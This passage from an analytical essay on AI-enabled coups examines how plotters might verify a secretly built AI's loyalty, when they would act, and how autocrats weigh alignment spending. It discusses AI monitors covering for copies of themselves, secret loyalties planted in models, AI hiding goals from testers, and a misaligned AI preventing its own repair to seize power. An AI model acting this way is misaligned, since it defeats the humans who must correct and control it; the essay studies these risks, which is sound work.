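| 1,000 copies, plus 1,000 of a second model that misses 80% of what the first cannot see | 60% |
| 1,000 copies, plus 1,000 of a second model with unrelated blind spots | 75% |
| 1,000 copies, plus 10 people with unrelated blind spots | 60% |

In this example, ten people add as much as a thousand copies of a second, similar model, and far more than another 99,000 copies of the first. The size of the benefit depends entirely on the overlap, which is invented for the example. If only 5% of flaws were invisible to the model, a thousand copies would find the other 95%, and a plotter would lose very little by having no human reviewers.

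### When the reviewer has the same flaw

An AI reviewer trained the same way as the system may share its hidden aim, and so may approve the system on purpose. In the earlier made-up example, a system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and an honest check would catch the misalignment half the time. Suppose also that a misaligned reviewer would approve anything.

| Who approves the system | Chance that it is misaligned after approval |
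|---|---|
| An honest person | 5.3% |
| An unrelated model, itself 10% likely to be misaligned | 5.8% |
| A related model, misaligned in 80% of the cases where the system is | 9.1% |
| A copy of the system | 10% |

Approval from copies of the system, even a thousand of them, is no evidence that it is aligned, because the copies are misaligned exactly when it is. A plotter could ask another model to vouch for the reviewer, but he would then need a reason to trust that model too. To end this chain, he needs a reviewer he trusts on other grounds, such as a competent person or a model with a long record. Honest companies have the same problem, but outsiders can help them solve it.

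The table shows the worst case, since misaligned copies may not protect one another. An agent that cheats to get a good score gains nothing by hiding another agent's cheating unless both benefit, and the Opus 4.8 monitor did report other copies of Opus 4.8. But many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to help the group, and in the test by Treutlein and colleagues, even one of the harmless models gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. A copy's approval is therefore some evidence against ordinary misbehaviour, but perhaps very little evidence against misbehaviour in pursuit of a shared aim, which plotters should fear most.

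### Reviewers from elsewhere

Plotters could look for AI reviewers with different training. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, and Anthropic wrote that its work on OpenAI's models had helped it improve its own tools. Plotters can't propose such an exchange, but they could pay to use a rival's model. The rival's servers would then process material about their secret system, and someone at the company might look at it.

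Open-weight models avoid that risk because plotters could run one privately, as Hugging Face did to analyse the attack on its systems. But officers on a classified network might be limited to the models already available there. An open-weight model may also be too weak to understand the system it is checking, and the strongest ones may share many of that system's blind spots.

An older model from the company's own archive is probably the best AI reviewer that corporate plotters could get, because many people have tested and used it and nobody has altered it for the plot. However, it would be less capable than the new system and share much of its training data. Sonnet 5's success with the early Opus 4.8 is only modest reassurance about the difference in capability, because the two scored almost the same, 156 and 158, on an index of AI capabilities. The difference would be much larger if the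 plotters relied on a system far more capable than any older model.

Like a human auditor, an unaltered AI reviewer might find the secret loyalty and then either describe it in its report or refuse to continue. The plotters could instead use a reviewer trained to keep quiet about the loyalty, but they would then have to trust that a model trained to hide one finding would tell them about all the others.

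## How much risk plotters accept

A plotter with few human reviewers, and AI reviewers he can't fully trust, may never be sure that his AI is loyal. He may go ahead anyway, since people who attempt coups have often accepted odds that would deter most people.

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. To count as successful, the perpetrators had to hold power for only seven days. Powell and Thyne checked 14 earlier datasets against news reports and kept only illegal, overt attempts by soldiers or other insiders to remove a head of government. They left out power grabs by sitting leaders and plots that never became attempts.

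Newer figures are similar. In the Cline Center registry, which defines coups more broadly, about 54% of coup attempts succeeded. The share falls to 41% if thwarted conspiracies also count as failures.

We can't tell from these rates what the plotters expected. *coups and regimes*, a statistical study of when coups occur, argues that the expected outcome strongly affects whether anyone attempts one. If so, most attempts on record looked promising to the plotters, and many of those who failed must have overestimated their chances. A success rate of about half could come from people who knowingly took an even bet, or from people who wrongly thought they had an 80% chance.

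The record of coups is also better evidence about officers than about company executives. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) reports that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020 and civilians led only a few.

### What happens to those who fail

Some plotters die in the attempt. In August 2026 young soldiers in Niger's capital rose against General Abdourahamane Tiani, who had taken power in a coup three years earlier. Dozens of soldiers were killed or arrested, according to The New Indian Express' *Dozens of soldiers killed or arrested after an apparent mutiny* (2026). Christian Malanga, who led an attack on the presidential palace in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2024, died in a shootout. A military court sentenced 37 of the 51 defendants to death, TRT World's *DRC hands down death sentences to six foreigners, 31 others* reports.

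Others spend much of their lives in prison. A South Korean court sentenced former president Yoon Suk Yeol to life in prison for his failed attempt to impose martial law in 2024 (Geo News, *Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence for insurrection in South Korea*). In September 2026, five of the commanders who had helped him received sentences of nine to 18 years (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). Low rank does not always protect people. eNCA's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2026) describes a cadet who is still serving a life sentence after the failed coup in Turkey.

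But many plotters get off lightly. TPM's *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account*, by political scientists who keep a dataset of coup attempts since the Second World War, reports that most leaders of failed coups survive and cites an estimate that 40% of conspirators receive relatively light punishment. Governments often just demote them, dismiss them or send them abroad. A few later take power. Jerry Rawlings led a failed coup in Ghana in May 1979 and a successful one the next month, and Hugo Chávez went to prison for a failed coup in 1992 but won Venezuela's presidency in 1998.

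Courts rarely convict the most senior plotters. *How to Bring Authoritarians to Justice* counts only eleven former heads of government convicted of coups or self-coups (power grabs by sitting leaders) since 1946, though this count seems to predate Yoon's conviction. A plotter faces roughly an even chance of failure, and the consequences might range from early retirement to execution.

### A rule for when to act

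A plotter who relies on AI needs two things to go right. The seizure has to work, and the AI then has to serve him. Let c be the chance that the seizure works, a the chance that the AI serves him if it does, and s the value to him of doing nothing, on a scale where ruling is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. If he cares only about his own prospects, he acts when

c × a > s

As an example with invented values, suppose c is 0.6, slightly better than the historical record. A comfortable leader who values his present life at s = 0.4 needs a to be above 0.67. A leader who expects to go to prison if he does nothing might have an s of only 0.1, so he needs a to be above only 0.17.

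| Value of doing nothing (s) | Lowest a at which he acts | Chance, at that a, that the seizure works but the AI doesn't serve him |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 50% |

Under this rule, the more useful an AI is for seizing power, the less reliable it has to be before a plotter thinks it worth using. If better AI raises c from 0.6 to 0.9, the comfortable leader will act once a is above 44%, and the one facing prison will act once a is above 11%.

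Light punishment has a similar effect. The rule assigns every failure a value of 0, but a plotter who expects only exile might value a failed coup at 0.2. With c at 0.6, the comfortable leader's threshold falls from 67% to 53%, and the desperate leader's from 17% to about 3%.

Most importantly, the rule leaves out the harm to everyone else. If the leader facing prison has an AI with only a 20% chance of serving him, his chance of ruling is 12%. That is slightly better than doing nothing, so he goes ahead. The seizure has a 40% chance of failing, and a 48% chance of succeeding but leaving the country dependent on an AI system that pursues something its operator did not intend. Nobody else gains from the small improvement in his prospects, and even the outcome he hopes for is bad for most other people.

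No plotter will do this calculation exactly, but it helps separate the reasons someone might go ahead with an AI he has barely checked. He may have little to lose, or he may overestimate a, and there is research on both.

### Gambling for resurrection

Political scientists have studied leaders with little to lose mostly in wartime. In 1994, George Downs and David Rocke described how a leader who is losing a war may keep fighting because he expects to lose office anyway. This is called gambling for resurrection.

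Suppose a leader who accepts a poor peace settlement will end up in prison, which he values at 0.1. If he fights on, he has a 20% chance of a victory that would save him, which he values at 1. If he loses, he goes to the same prison. Fighting on is worth 0.28 to him, almost three times as much as settling. The extra deaths don't enter his calculation, because his own punishment can't get much worse.

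In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans argued that leaders of partly repressive regimes have the strongest reason to gamble when they are losing a war. A democratic leader who loses a war usually loses only his job, and a fully repressive dictator can often survive a modest defeat by crushing his opponents. The leader of a partly repressive regime may face exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat, so a disastrous one would leave him little worse off. Goemans's main case is Germany in the First World War. He argued that its leaders raised their war aims as their prospects got worse, because only large gains could save the regime at home.

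This is reasonable evidence that expected punishment affects how leaders take risks, but other explanations are hard to rule out. Germany's leaders may also have misjudged the war, or kept ambitions that had little to do with their own safety. *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* (Sudduth, 2020) cites a finding that coup attempts are about 82% more likely during a civil war than in peacetime. Officers may act then because doing nothing has become dangerous, but a civil war also gives them new grievances and troops who are already mobilised.

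Some rulers have good reason to fear losing office. Powell (2023) reports in *coups norms and the fates of leaders* that nearly one in five African leaders removed by coups during the Cold War were killed. A ruler who expects to be killed after losing office would see little value in doing nothing.

Ordinary soldiers can be desperate too. allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* attributes the revolt in Niger mainly to anger among front-line troops, who were dying in the fight against jihadist groups while the Presidential Guard had the best equipment and the safest postings. A mutiny may have seemed less risky to soldiers who already faced death at the front.

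A company's chief executive normally has much more to lose than they did, but a plot can make its leader desperate. Before he has done anything illegal, he can drop the idea and go back to a comfortable life, so his s is 0.4. Once he has planted a secret loyalty in the company's AI, investigators might find it years later even if he never uses it. His s might then fall to 0.1, which would lower the minimum a he would accept from 67% to 17%. If a test then suggests that the AI has only a 40% chance of obeying him, he will probably go ahead, although the same result would have stopped him at the start. Plotters also learn most about their AI late in the plot, when bad news is least likely to change their minds.

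Harsh punishment therefore deters people from starting, but it also gives those who have started a reason to continue. TPM notes that leaders who have committed crimes in office can similarly have a reason to fight to stay, because they may be punished after they leave. A government could keep the deterrent but weaken the reason to continue by treating plotters much more leniently if they confess and hand over the altered AI before trying to use it.

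### Whether power makes people optimistic

A leader might also accept a large risk because he doesn't see it. Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky tested whether power has this effect in five studies, reported in *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (2006). People who generally felt powerful, or who had been prompted to think about power, judged risks more optimistically and made riskier choices, such as revealing more about their interests in a negotiation.

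If this applied to heads of state and executives, power would raise their estimates of both c and a without improving the plan or the AI. But the evidence that it applies to them is weak. Feeling powerful for a few minutes in a laboratory is very different from running a company for ten years, and many experiments that relied on this kind of prompting have not replicated well. In a 2015 study of 200 people, Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested the related claim that an expansive posture makes people feel powerful and take more risks. The participants reported feeling more powerful but did not take more risks.

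Researchers also disagree about people whose power is insecure, the group that matters most here. Jennifer Jordan and colleagues (2011) found that people with insecure power took more risks than those with secure power. Jon Maner and colleagues (2007) found that people who strongly wanted power became more cautious when they held it, particularly if they might lose it. Plotters probably want power more than most people do, so the second finding is a reason to doubt that they would be reckless.

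Loyal staff flatter their leaders and filter what they report to them, which may be a more plausible cause of overconfidence than any psychological effect of power itself.

### The most confident plotter acts first

Even if plotters are no more optimistic than anyone else on average, those who act will tend to be the ones who overestimated their AI. A 2016 paper by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg calls the general problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take some action alone, and each independently and imperfectly estimates whether it is a good idea. One person's mistake is then enough for the action to happen, and a large enough mistake becomes more likely as more people are able to act.

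Suppose ten leaders could each attempt an AI-enabled power grab with equally reliable AI, and the true a is 0.5. Their estimates of a are right on average but have a standard deviation of 0.15, so about two thirds of them fall between 0.35 and 0.65. On average, the most confident of the ten will put a at about 0.73. If all ten are comfortable leaders with c at 0.6 and s at 0.4, he acts because he thinks his chance of ruling is about 44%, which is above s. His actual chance is 30%, so he would have done better not to try.

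| Number of potential plotters | Average estimate of the most confident one | Chance that at least one of them acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 76% |
| 30 | 0.81 | 99% |

Bostrom and colleagues wrote about people who all want what is best for everyone, but the same arithmetic applies to selfish plotters, as long as each can act alone and judges the risk independently.

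The curse is weaker if the potential plotters make the same mistakes. If all ten rely on the same published research and similar AI auditors, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the most confident estimate falls to about 0.66 on average. The strength of the curse also depends on the number of potential plotters. Only a few companies and governments have the most capable AI, though each has several people who might be able to misuse it.

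People who know about the curse can also correct for it, by comparing their estimates with everyone else's or by holding back when others in the same position have done so. A company deciding openly whether a model is safe to release can do both quite easily, by publishing its evidence or asking outsiders for their own estimates. A plotter can't ask other potential plotters how reliable they think their AI is, and those who looked at the evidence and gave up don't announce it. He could still reason that anyone as confident as he is has probably overestimated the AI's reliability, but he would have to distrust his own judgement when nobody around him has given him a reason to.

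### Accepting the risk and misjudging it

Two plotters can take the same risk for different reasons. Suppose a, the chance that the AI serves the plotter, is 0.3 for each, and c is again 0.6, so each has an 18% chance of ruling. The first faces prison, with s at 0.1, and goes ahead knowing his odds. The second is comfortable, with s at 0.4, but goes ahead because he believes a is 0.8, which would give him a 48% chance of ruling.

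An honest and convincing report on the AI would stop the second plotter but not the first. Secrecy therefore matters mainly for the second plotter, because it removes the people who might have written that report or persuaded him to believe it. For the first plotter, more reviewers would help only if they found a flaw that somebody could fix. He would still value that, because even a plotter who accepts a bad risk would prefer a smaller one.

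Coup records don't show whether plotters more often misjudge the risk or knowingly accept it, because they list what people did, not what they believed. Kokotajlo's prediction about secret AGI projects concerns people who sincerely misjudge the risk. The AI Futures Project's hope that some executives will be scared off seems well founded for a comfortable executive who sees the evidence clearly, but a desperate one needs little confidence to go ahead.

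In practice the two motives probably mix. A leader who fears prison has a strong incentive to believe his AI will save him, and may stop asking questions once he hears an answer he likes.

### Reasons for caution

Most people who could attempt a coup never do. The 457 attempts that Powell and Thyne count average between seven and eight a year worldwide, and attempts have become less frequent since the 1960s. The decision rule suggests one reason. If doing nothing is worth more than c, no AI is reliable enough to make an attempt worthwhile. For example, a rich and admired chief executive who values his present life at 0.7 would not join a plot with a 60% chance of success, even if his AI were certain to obey him.

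Rulers can also wait. In February 2020 Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, brought armed soldiers into the legislature during a dispute with the opposition, then backed down. TPM calls him the only leader of a failed self-coup in its authors' dataset to have kept his office. His party won a huge majority the following year and has since removed presidential term limits. A leader who can get what he wants gradually has little reason to risk everything on an AI he hasn't properly tested, and he could invest in alignment first.

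But wealth and status do not guarantee caution, because the scale in the rule compares a person's present life with how much he wants to rule. If a billionaire thinks ruling would be ten times as good as his present life, his s is 0.1, the same as that of the leader facing prison. Such people may be rare, but the most ambitious of many potential plotters is the most likely to act, so the unilateralist's curse applies to ambition as well as to confidence.

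Past coups are also an imperfect guide because none of them risked losing control of the state to a misaligned AI. The officers who failed in Niger endangered themselves and the people around them, but they could assume that other humans would still govern afterwards. A plotter willing to risk prison might not be willing to risk an AI takeover that would also threaten his children's future.

The rule can include this fear by scoring betrayal by the AI as worse than an ordinary failure. Suppose a plotter values betrayal at −1, as far below failure as ruling is above it. With c at 0.6, the leader facing prison now needs a to be above 58% instead of 17%, and the comfortable leader needs it above 83%. A plotter who feels this way would turn down many gambles that a traditional coup plotter might accept. Arthur Compton evidently felt this way about the danger of igniting the atmosphere, though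 Hitler, at least in Speer's account, did not.

The same fear can instead push a plotter to act if he thinks a rival is about to. Suppose the comfortable leader believes there is a 50% chance that somebody else will launch an AI that escapes everyone's control if he holds back. Doing nothing is then worth −0.3 to him on average, and he will act if his own AI has more than a 25% chance of obeying him. He may sincerely think this is the cautious choice. If he is wrong about the rival, as many scientists on the Manhattan Project were about Germany, he will have created a danger that did not exist.

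## Whether self-interest would make an autocrat invest in alignment

A plotter could improve his odds by working on alignment before he acts. Even one who cares only about his own survival has reason to do so, because an AI that turns on its operator threatens him first. If that motive is strong enough, plotters might look for good reviewers, wait for their results and end up with AI about as safe as an open project's.

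### Rulers who fear their own guards

In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Nexus* (2024), points out that no Roman emperor or Soviet premier fell to a democratic revolution, but that all of them had to fear subordinates who might overthrow them or turn them into puppets. He thinks dictators have every reason to avoid building a machine that is stronger than they are and that they can't control. Rulers have often acted on such fears, for instance by promoting loyal officers over able ones. A ruler willing to weaken his army to stay safe might also delay an AI project.

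Harari nevertheless expects dictatorships to be easier for an AI to take over. SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus* quotes him as saying that dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". An AI that learned to manipulate a US president might still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. In a dictatorship it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

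Suspicion might not protect such a ruler. An AI could tell him that the engineer who found a flaw in it works for a rival, and a man who expects treason from people may believe that more readily than the engineer's report. Harari's contrast also depends on institutions that can resist, and an executive coup removes them, so a president who succeeded in one would make his country easier for an AI to take over. All this is conjecture, since nobody has seen an AI manipulate a ruler into giving up power.

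Davidson thinks the answer depends on whether the ruler knows his AI is misaligned. He told Filan that a president who knows this would be unwise to give the AI a robot army, but one who wrongly believes it is aligned might well do so, stage his coup and lay the groundwork for an AI takeover. Davidson adds that people who worry about misalignment mostly have in mind an AI that seems aligned but isn't. If he is right, fear of misalignment gives a ruler little protection from the most worrying kind unless it makes him look for faults he can't yet see.

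Filan suggested that company plotters have a special reason to fear misalignment. Planting a secret loyalty requires an AI that can hide a goal from testers, and such an AI might also be hiding another goal from the plotters. Davidson replied that an AI able to deceive isn't necessarily inclined to. Plotters could train the AI to pass outsiders' tests while keeping better tests of their own that it had never practised on. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI can scheme unaided, because a million AIs planning a deception together can achieve far more than one AI improvising.

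Davidson's reply is plausible for the first systems that could hold a secret loyalty, but it weakens as models get better at recognising tests they have never seen, which already seems to be happening.

### What the ruler would pay for

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) warns of a "bad principal problem", in which better alignment helps a person who wants to misuse the AI that serves him. An autocrat wants an AI that is aligned with its operator. He has no reason to invest in making it show restraint towards other people, and has some reason to remove that restraint.

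Developers can train a model to obey without training it to avoid harm. Guest and colleagues describe how OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards trained it to avoid harm. A tester of the earlier version posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, and the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. OpenAI never planned to release that version, but a plotter could deliberately stop training at the same stage.

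Governments may have similar priorities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states will demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, and that states that don't prioritise power will probably lose influence to those that do. If such a state spent heavily on alignment, an accidental AI takeover would be less likely, but the state could become more dangerous to everyone else.

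Even a ruler who cares only about operator alignment may invest too much in visible obedience and too little in removing hidden faults. His staff can easily test obedience by giving the AI a thousand orders and counting how many it carries out, and each improvement makes the AI more useful to him immediately. Removing a hidden fault brings no such benefit, because the AI would probably have carried out the same orders with the fault still there.

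*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes an argument that a system smarter than the people around it may also conceal the fault until they can no longer interfere. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that developers have so far relied on people to spot and penalise bad behaviour, which stops working once people can't recognise it. A ruler could therefore spend a great deal on making the system obedient, see its scores rise and become more confident in it while the fault remains.

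The two kinds of work overlap, since engineers who investigate why the AI ignored one order in a thousand may discover a much worse problem. But a ruler who sees the AI obey the other 999 may not ask for an investigation.

### Where his spending would stop

A self-interested ruler should keep paying for further rounds of testing and repair as long as

fall in the chance of betrayal × his loss if betrayed > cost of the round

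An autocrat would weigh the cost of each round of alignment work against his own loss if the AI were misaligned, while society would weigh it against everyone's loss. That total is far larger, so society would want him to continue after he had stopped.

As an invented example, suppose a ruler's AI starts with a 40% chance of betraying him, and each round of alignment work halves the remaining chance and takes 1 unit of resources. If the AI betrayed him, the ruler would lose 50 units and everyone together would lose 5,000.

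| Round | Chance of betrayal afterwards | Value of the round to the ruler | Value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 5 | 500 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 1.25 | 125 |
| 5 | 1.25% | 0.6 | 63 |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.02 | 2 |
| 11 | 0.02% | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The ruler stops after four rounds and society would stop after ten, so he accepts a risk 64 times as high as society would. (Most people would rather he didn't seize power at all, but the comparison shows how careful they would want him to be if he did.) Still, in this example self-interest leads him to cut the chance of betrayal from 40% to 2.5%.

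A plotter would stop earlier than an established ruler, because every round takes time and may require another person who could expose him. If that raises his loss per round to 3 units, he stops after two rounds, with a 10% chance of betrayal. An open project doesn't have this extra loss.

Misjudging the danger does more damage than either selfishness or secrecy. If the ruler believes the initial chance of betrayal is 3%, he expects the first round to be worth only 0.75 units to him, so he buys no rounds and the true chance stays at 40%.

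A modest investment in alignment can also make things worse for everyone else. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society. The comfortable leader in the earlier decision rule acts only if his AI has more than a 67% chance of serving him, so at 50% he does not attempt a seizure. If some alignment work raises the figure to 75%, he attempts it, and if the seizure has a 60% chance of working, the country then has a 15% chance of ending up under an AI that serves nobody's intentions.

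### Why he might not hear the truth

Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, argues that dictators can't know whether their people really support them, because neither force nor money can reveal what people think. His example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every available prize, guests begged him to sing after dinner, and he announced that only the Greeks really listened to music. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him and the less he knows about threats to himself.

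Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Communist ruler of Romania, is a more recent case. According to Harari, Ceauşescu's secret police had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers at its peak. Yet when he addressed a crowd in Bucharest in late 1989, the jeering visibly shocked him, and he was dead within four days.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned Wintrobe's idea into a mathematical model. Let p be the chance that the ruler is popular, and let q be the chance that people who dislike him pretend otherwise, which rises with repression. After a show of support, the chance that he really is popular is

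p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

The same formula applies to a report that an AI is loyal. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being loyal, and the ruler's staff would certainly notice if it weren't. If they would hide the bad news 20% of the time, a favourable report raises the chance of loyalty to 88%. If they would hide it 90% of the time, the chance rises only to about 63%. A ruler who doesn't realise how much his staff fear him will believe the chance is 88% when it is really about 63%.

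In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, repression does not always leave a ruler less secure. A very repressive ruler knows that applause means little, and he can mobilise his security forces easily, so he does so whether or not there is a threat. He gambles at moderate levels of repression, where he may take the applause as genuine, as Ceauşescu did. A ruler could be as cautious with AI, assuming that every system is disloyal and keeping human soldiers ready to stop it. But he would then give up much of what he wanted from AI, which was to depend less on people who can refuse him.

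The ruler is in a worse position with a misaligned AI than with the human opponents in the model. Those opponents are as unsure of his popularity as he is, and the feigned support that misleads him may also discourage them from challenging him. A misaligned AI may know its own aims perfectly well even when he does not.

Better technology for gathering information may not ensure that an autocrat learns of flaws in his AI. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting disease. When a new virus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials bypassed the system, punished a doctor who raised the alarm and kept announcing that there were no new cases. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, use the episode to argue that autocracies lack the elections, free press and open criticism that correct mistakes elsewhere. They expect AI to deepen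 the problem, because a ruler's ideology shapes what his systems optimise and how they interpret the results, so their output reflects his prejudices. Officials who feared the ruler could likewise bypass an automatic monitor built to report flaws in his AI.

Censorship can affect an AI even earlier, through its training data. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared word embeddings, which represent word meanings as numbers learned from text. Embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, linked concepts such as democracy and collective action to very different adjectives than embeddings trained on the uncensored Chinese-language Wikipedia. A ruler might welcome those associations in a public chatbot, but a similar system would serve him badly if he relied on it to warn him about unrest.

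Autocrats can sometimes find out what is going wrong. Farrell and colleagues mention a 2013 study that speculated that China was slow to delete some online complaints because they gave its leaders useful information. Xi Jinping also acknowledged that officials had gamed his anti-poverty targets by moving villagers into urban apartments. That failure eventually showed because people fell back into poverty, but a hidden flaw in an AI may not show until the AI acts on it.

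A plotter could reward anyone who finds a fault and promise not to punish them. His staff would have to believe the promise, which is hard when no court can enforce it.

### What China asks of its AI companies

China's published policies give some idea of what an authoritarian state pays attention to. But unlike a group of plotters, an established government can hire researchers openly and plan over decades. China's public rules also reveal nothing about what its army or security services test in private.

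In September 2025, China's most influential AI standards body, TC260, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that the framework shows growing concern about loss of control over AI, alongside the Communist Party's unwavering focus on the content of information. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it makes technical recommendations for every stage of an AI system's life. Companies don't have to follow it, however, as Longterm Wiki notes.

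In practice, Chinese authorities seem to put control of AI content ahead of alignment. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's largest AI conference, says the authorities are mainly concerned that AI output follows state rules and avoids politically sensitive topics. It adds that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges that people could lose control of AGI but ranks the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely in the near term (*AI Safety in China #24*).

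This is roughly what one would expect from a state that rewards visible obedience. An official can type a forbidden question into a chatbot and read the answer, but he can't as easily check whether the model has a hidden aim. There are other explanations, though. The think tank may be right about the near term, and some people told Asia Society that US limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with less of it for testing.

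Democracies also struggle to connect expertise with authority. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials with authority in both China and the US lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models, while the people who know most about testing often lack authority. In early 2026, Concordia AI reviewed frontier AI and found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated (*AI Safety in China*). That finding applied to frontier AI in general, not specifically to autocracies.

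Chinese policy is also changing. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety and that a state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its benchmark. A report on AI agents proposes eight new standards. Most address problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the report also includes limits on how independently agents may act and ways for people to intervene (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). Such controls may appeal to an autocrat because they work, up to a point, without anyone having to judge whether the AI is loyal.

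The rules and reports suggest that self-interest has led China's government to notice the danger but not yet to make it a priority, though they don't show how much China spends on finding hidden faults. Plotters who meant to put an AI in charge of soldiers would have more reason to worry, but much less time and far fewer people to deal with the danger.

### Would he knowingly accept a misaligned AI?

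The answer depends on how large the fault is and whether he knows about it.

If the AI ignored one order in 500 and admitted it when asked, a ruler would probably accept this small, known fault and correct it over time, much as companies release imperfect products.

He might also accept a small risk of an AI takeover. Filan asked whether a company's chief executive would attempt a coup if he were only 95% confident that the AI had no secret loyalty of its own. Filan's reasoning was that such people already have comfortable lives, so a 5% chance of hastening an AI takeover is a lot to risk. Davidson answered that the company might already have decided to release the system at a risk of 5%, or 0.5%, and that making the AI secretly loyal to the executive need not make him think it more likely to be misaligned. Filan pointed out that a coup also requires deploying the AI more widely, especially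 in the army. Davidson conceded that an executive who worried about misalignment would then hesitate, though he expects companies to deploy their AI widely anyway.

A ruler with anything to lose would keep an AI away from weapons if he knew it had a large fault, such as sabotaging a third of its orders in realistic trials. He might repair it, wait, or use it only for strategic advice. Using it only for advice would weaken his plan considerably. Davidson thinks a president could stage a coup with loyal military AI alone, because the strategy would be obvious, but finds it much less clear that exclusive access to a brilliant adviser would be enough. A desperate ruler might still use the faulty system, as the decision rule predicts.

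If the ruler doesn't know his AI has a fault, he has accepted at most the chance that his tests missed one, and he may not have thought about even that. Self-interest can make him look harder for faults, but he still has to decide when to stop looking, and he relies on his staff to tell him what they find. He can also avoid bad news by not asking for it.

Evidence from other people's AI could influence him in all three cases. Davidson grants that if everyone knew alignment was unsolved, solving it would make coups of this kind more likely, which implies that the unsolved problem now deters some people. Researchers who publish failures in ordinary models may therefore discourage plotters who would never let them test the plotters' own AI, but only if the plotters believe it has the same weaknesses.

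### Taking power first and repairing the AI later

A plotter could try to avoid the choice by using the AI as it is and fixing it after he takes power. He would then no longer have to hide, he could spend a state's budget on alignment, and no rival at home could hurry him.

Suppose that repairing the AI before seizing power would cut the chance that it is misaligned from 40% to 10%, but would also create a 25% chance that the plot is exposed. If the seizure otherwise has a 60% chance of working, the would-be autocrat who repairs first would rule with a loyal AI about 41% of the time. If he acts at once, his chance of doing so depends on whether a misaligned AI would betray him before he could repair it.

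| Chance that a misaligned AI acts before the repair | Chance that he ends up ruling with a loyal AI |
|---|---|
| 50% | 48% |
| 81% | 41% |
| 90% | 38% |

With these invented figures, the autocrat does better to act at once unless he thinks the chance that a misaligned AI would take power instead of him is above about 81%. Acting at once is much more dangerous for everyone else. If that chance is 50%, the probability that the seizure succeeds and the AI then betrays him is 12%, compared with 4.5% if he repairs the AI first.

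He may well underestimate how often a misaligned AI would act before he repaired it. A system that wants to keep its aims has a reason to prevent the repair, and announcing the repair in advance tells it how long it has to do so. The table also applies only if he would still want to repair the AI. By then it would have obeyed him throughout the power grab, when he was in the most danger, and he would probably take that as proof of its loyalty, although a misaligned AI that needed him in power might have done the same.

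An autocrat could reduce the risk of misalignment by seizing power with an older, weaker model that many people had tested, then building a more capable one in the open. This would be prudent if the older model were good enough to win, but in that case his rivals and the government might have something just as good.

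## What a hidden flaw does once the plotters depend on the system

A plotter who decides to act has to put the AI in charge of much of the operation, however little he knows about its aims. In an April 2025 discussion with readers on the Alignment Forum, Lukas Finnveden, who works at Redwood Research and co-wrote Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, argued that anyone attempting such a coup would "make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power on their own behalf". The plotter has to trust the AI to seize power for him, and he can't easily use people to control it because most people oppose his plan.

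This argument is about how much damage a flaw can do, so it would apply even if the plotters' AI were no more likely to be misaligned than an honest company's. If secrecy also makes hidden misalignment more likely, the two problems compound.

### From a fault to a takeover

To carry out a plot, the AI needs permissions nobody would normally give it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chief executive has switched off monitors that exist mainly to catch spies and hackers but also watch for misaligned behaviour. Copies of the AI then plant a secret loyalty to him in the next generation. If those copies had wanted to make the next generation loyal to themselves instead, they could have asked for exactly the same access and given him the same reasons.

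The plotter then has to spread the AI widely, and faster than his competitors spread theirs. Davidson noted on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast, that the coup is much less likely to work if another company's AI controls half the army. Spreading the AI this quickly leaves less time for testing and keeps out a competing system that might have resisted a misaligned one.

As AI replaces staff, small faults become harder to correct. If an AI sent ammunition to the wrong base, a supply officer would normally phone someone and cancel the order. Once AI runs the warehouses, trucks and communications, there may be no officer to make the call.

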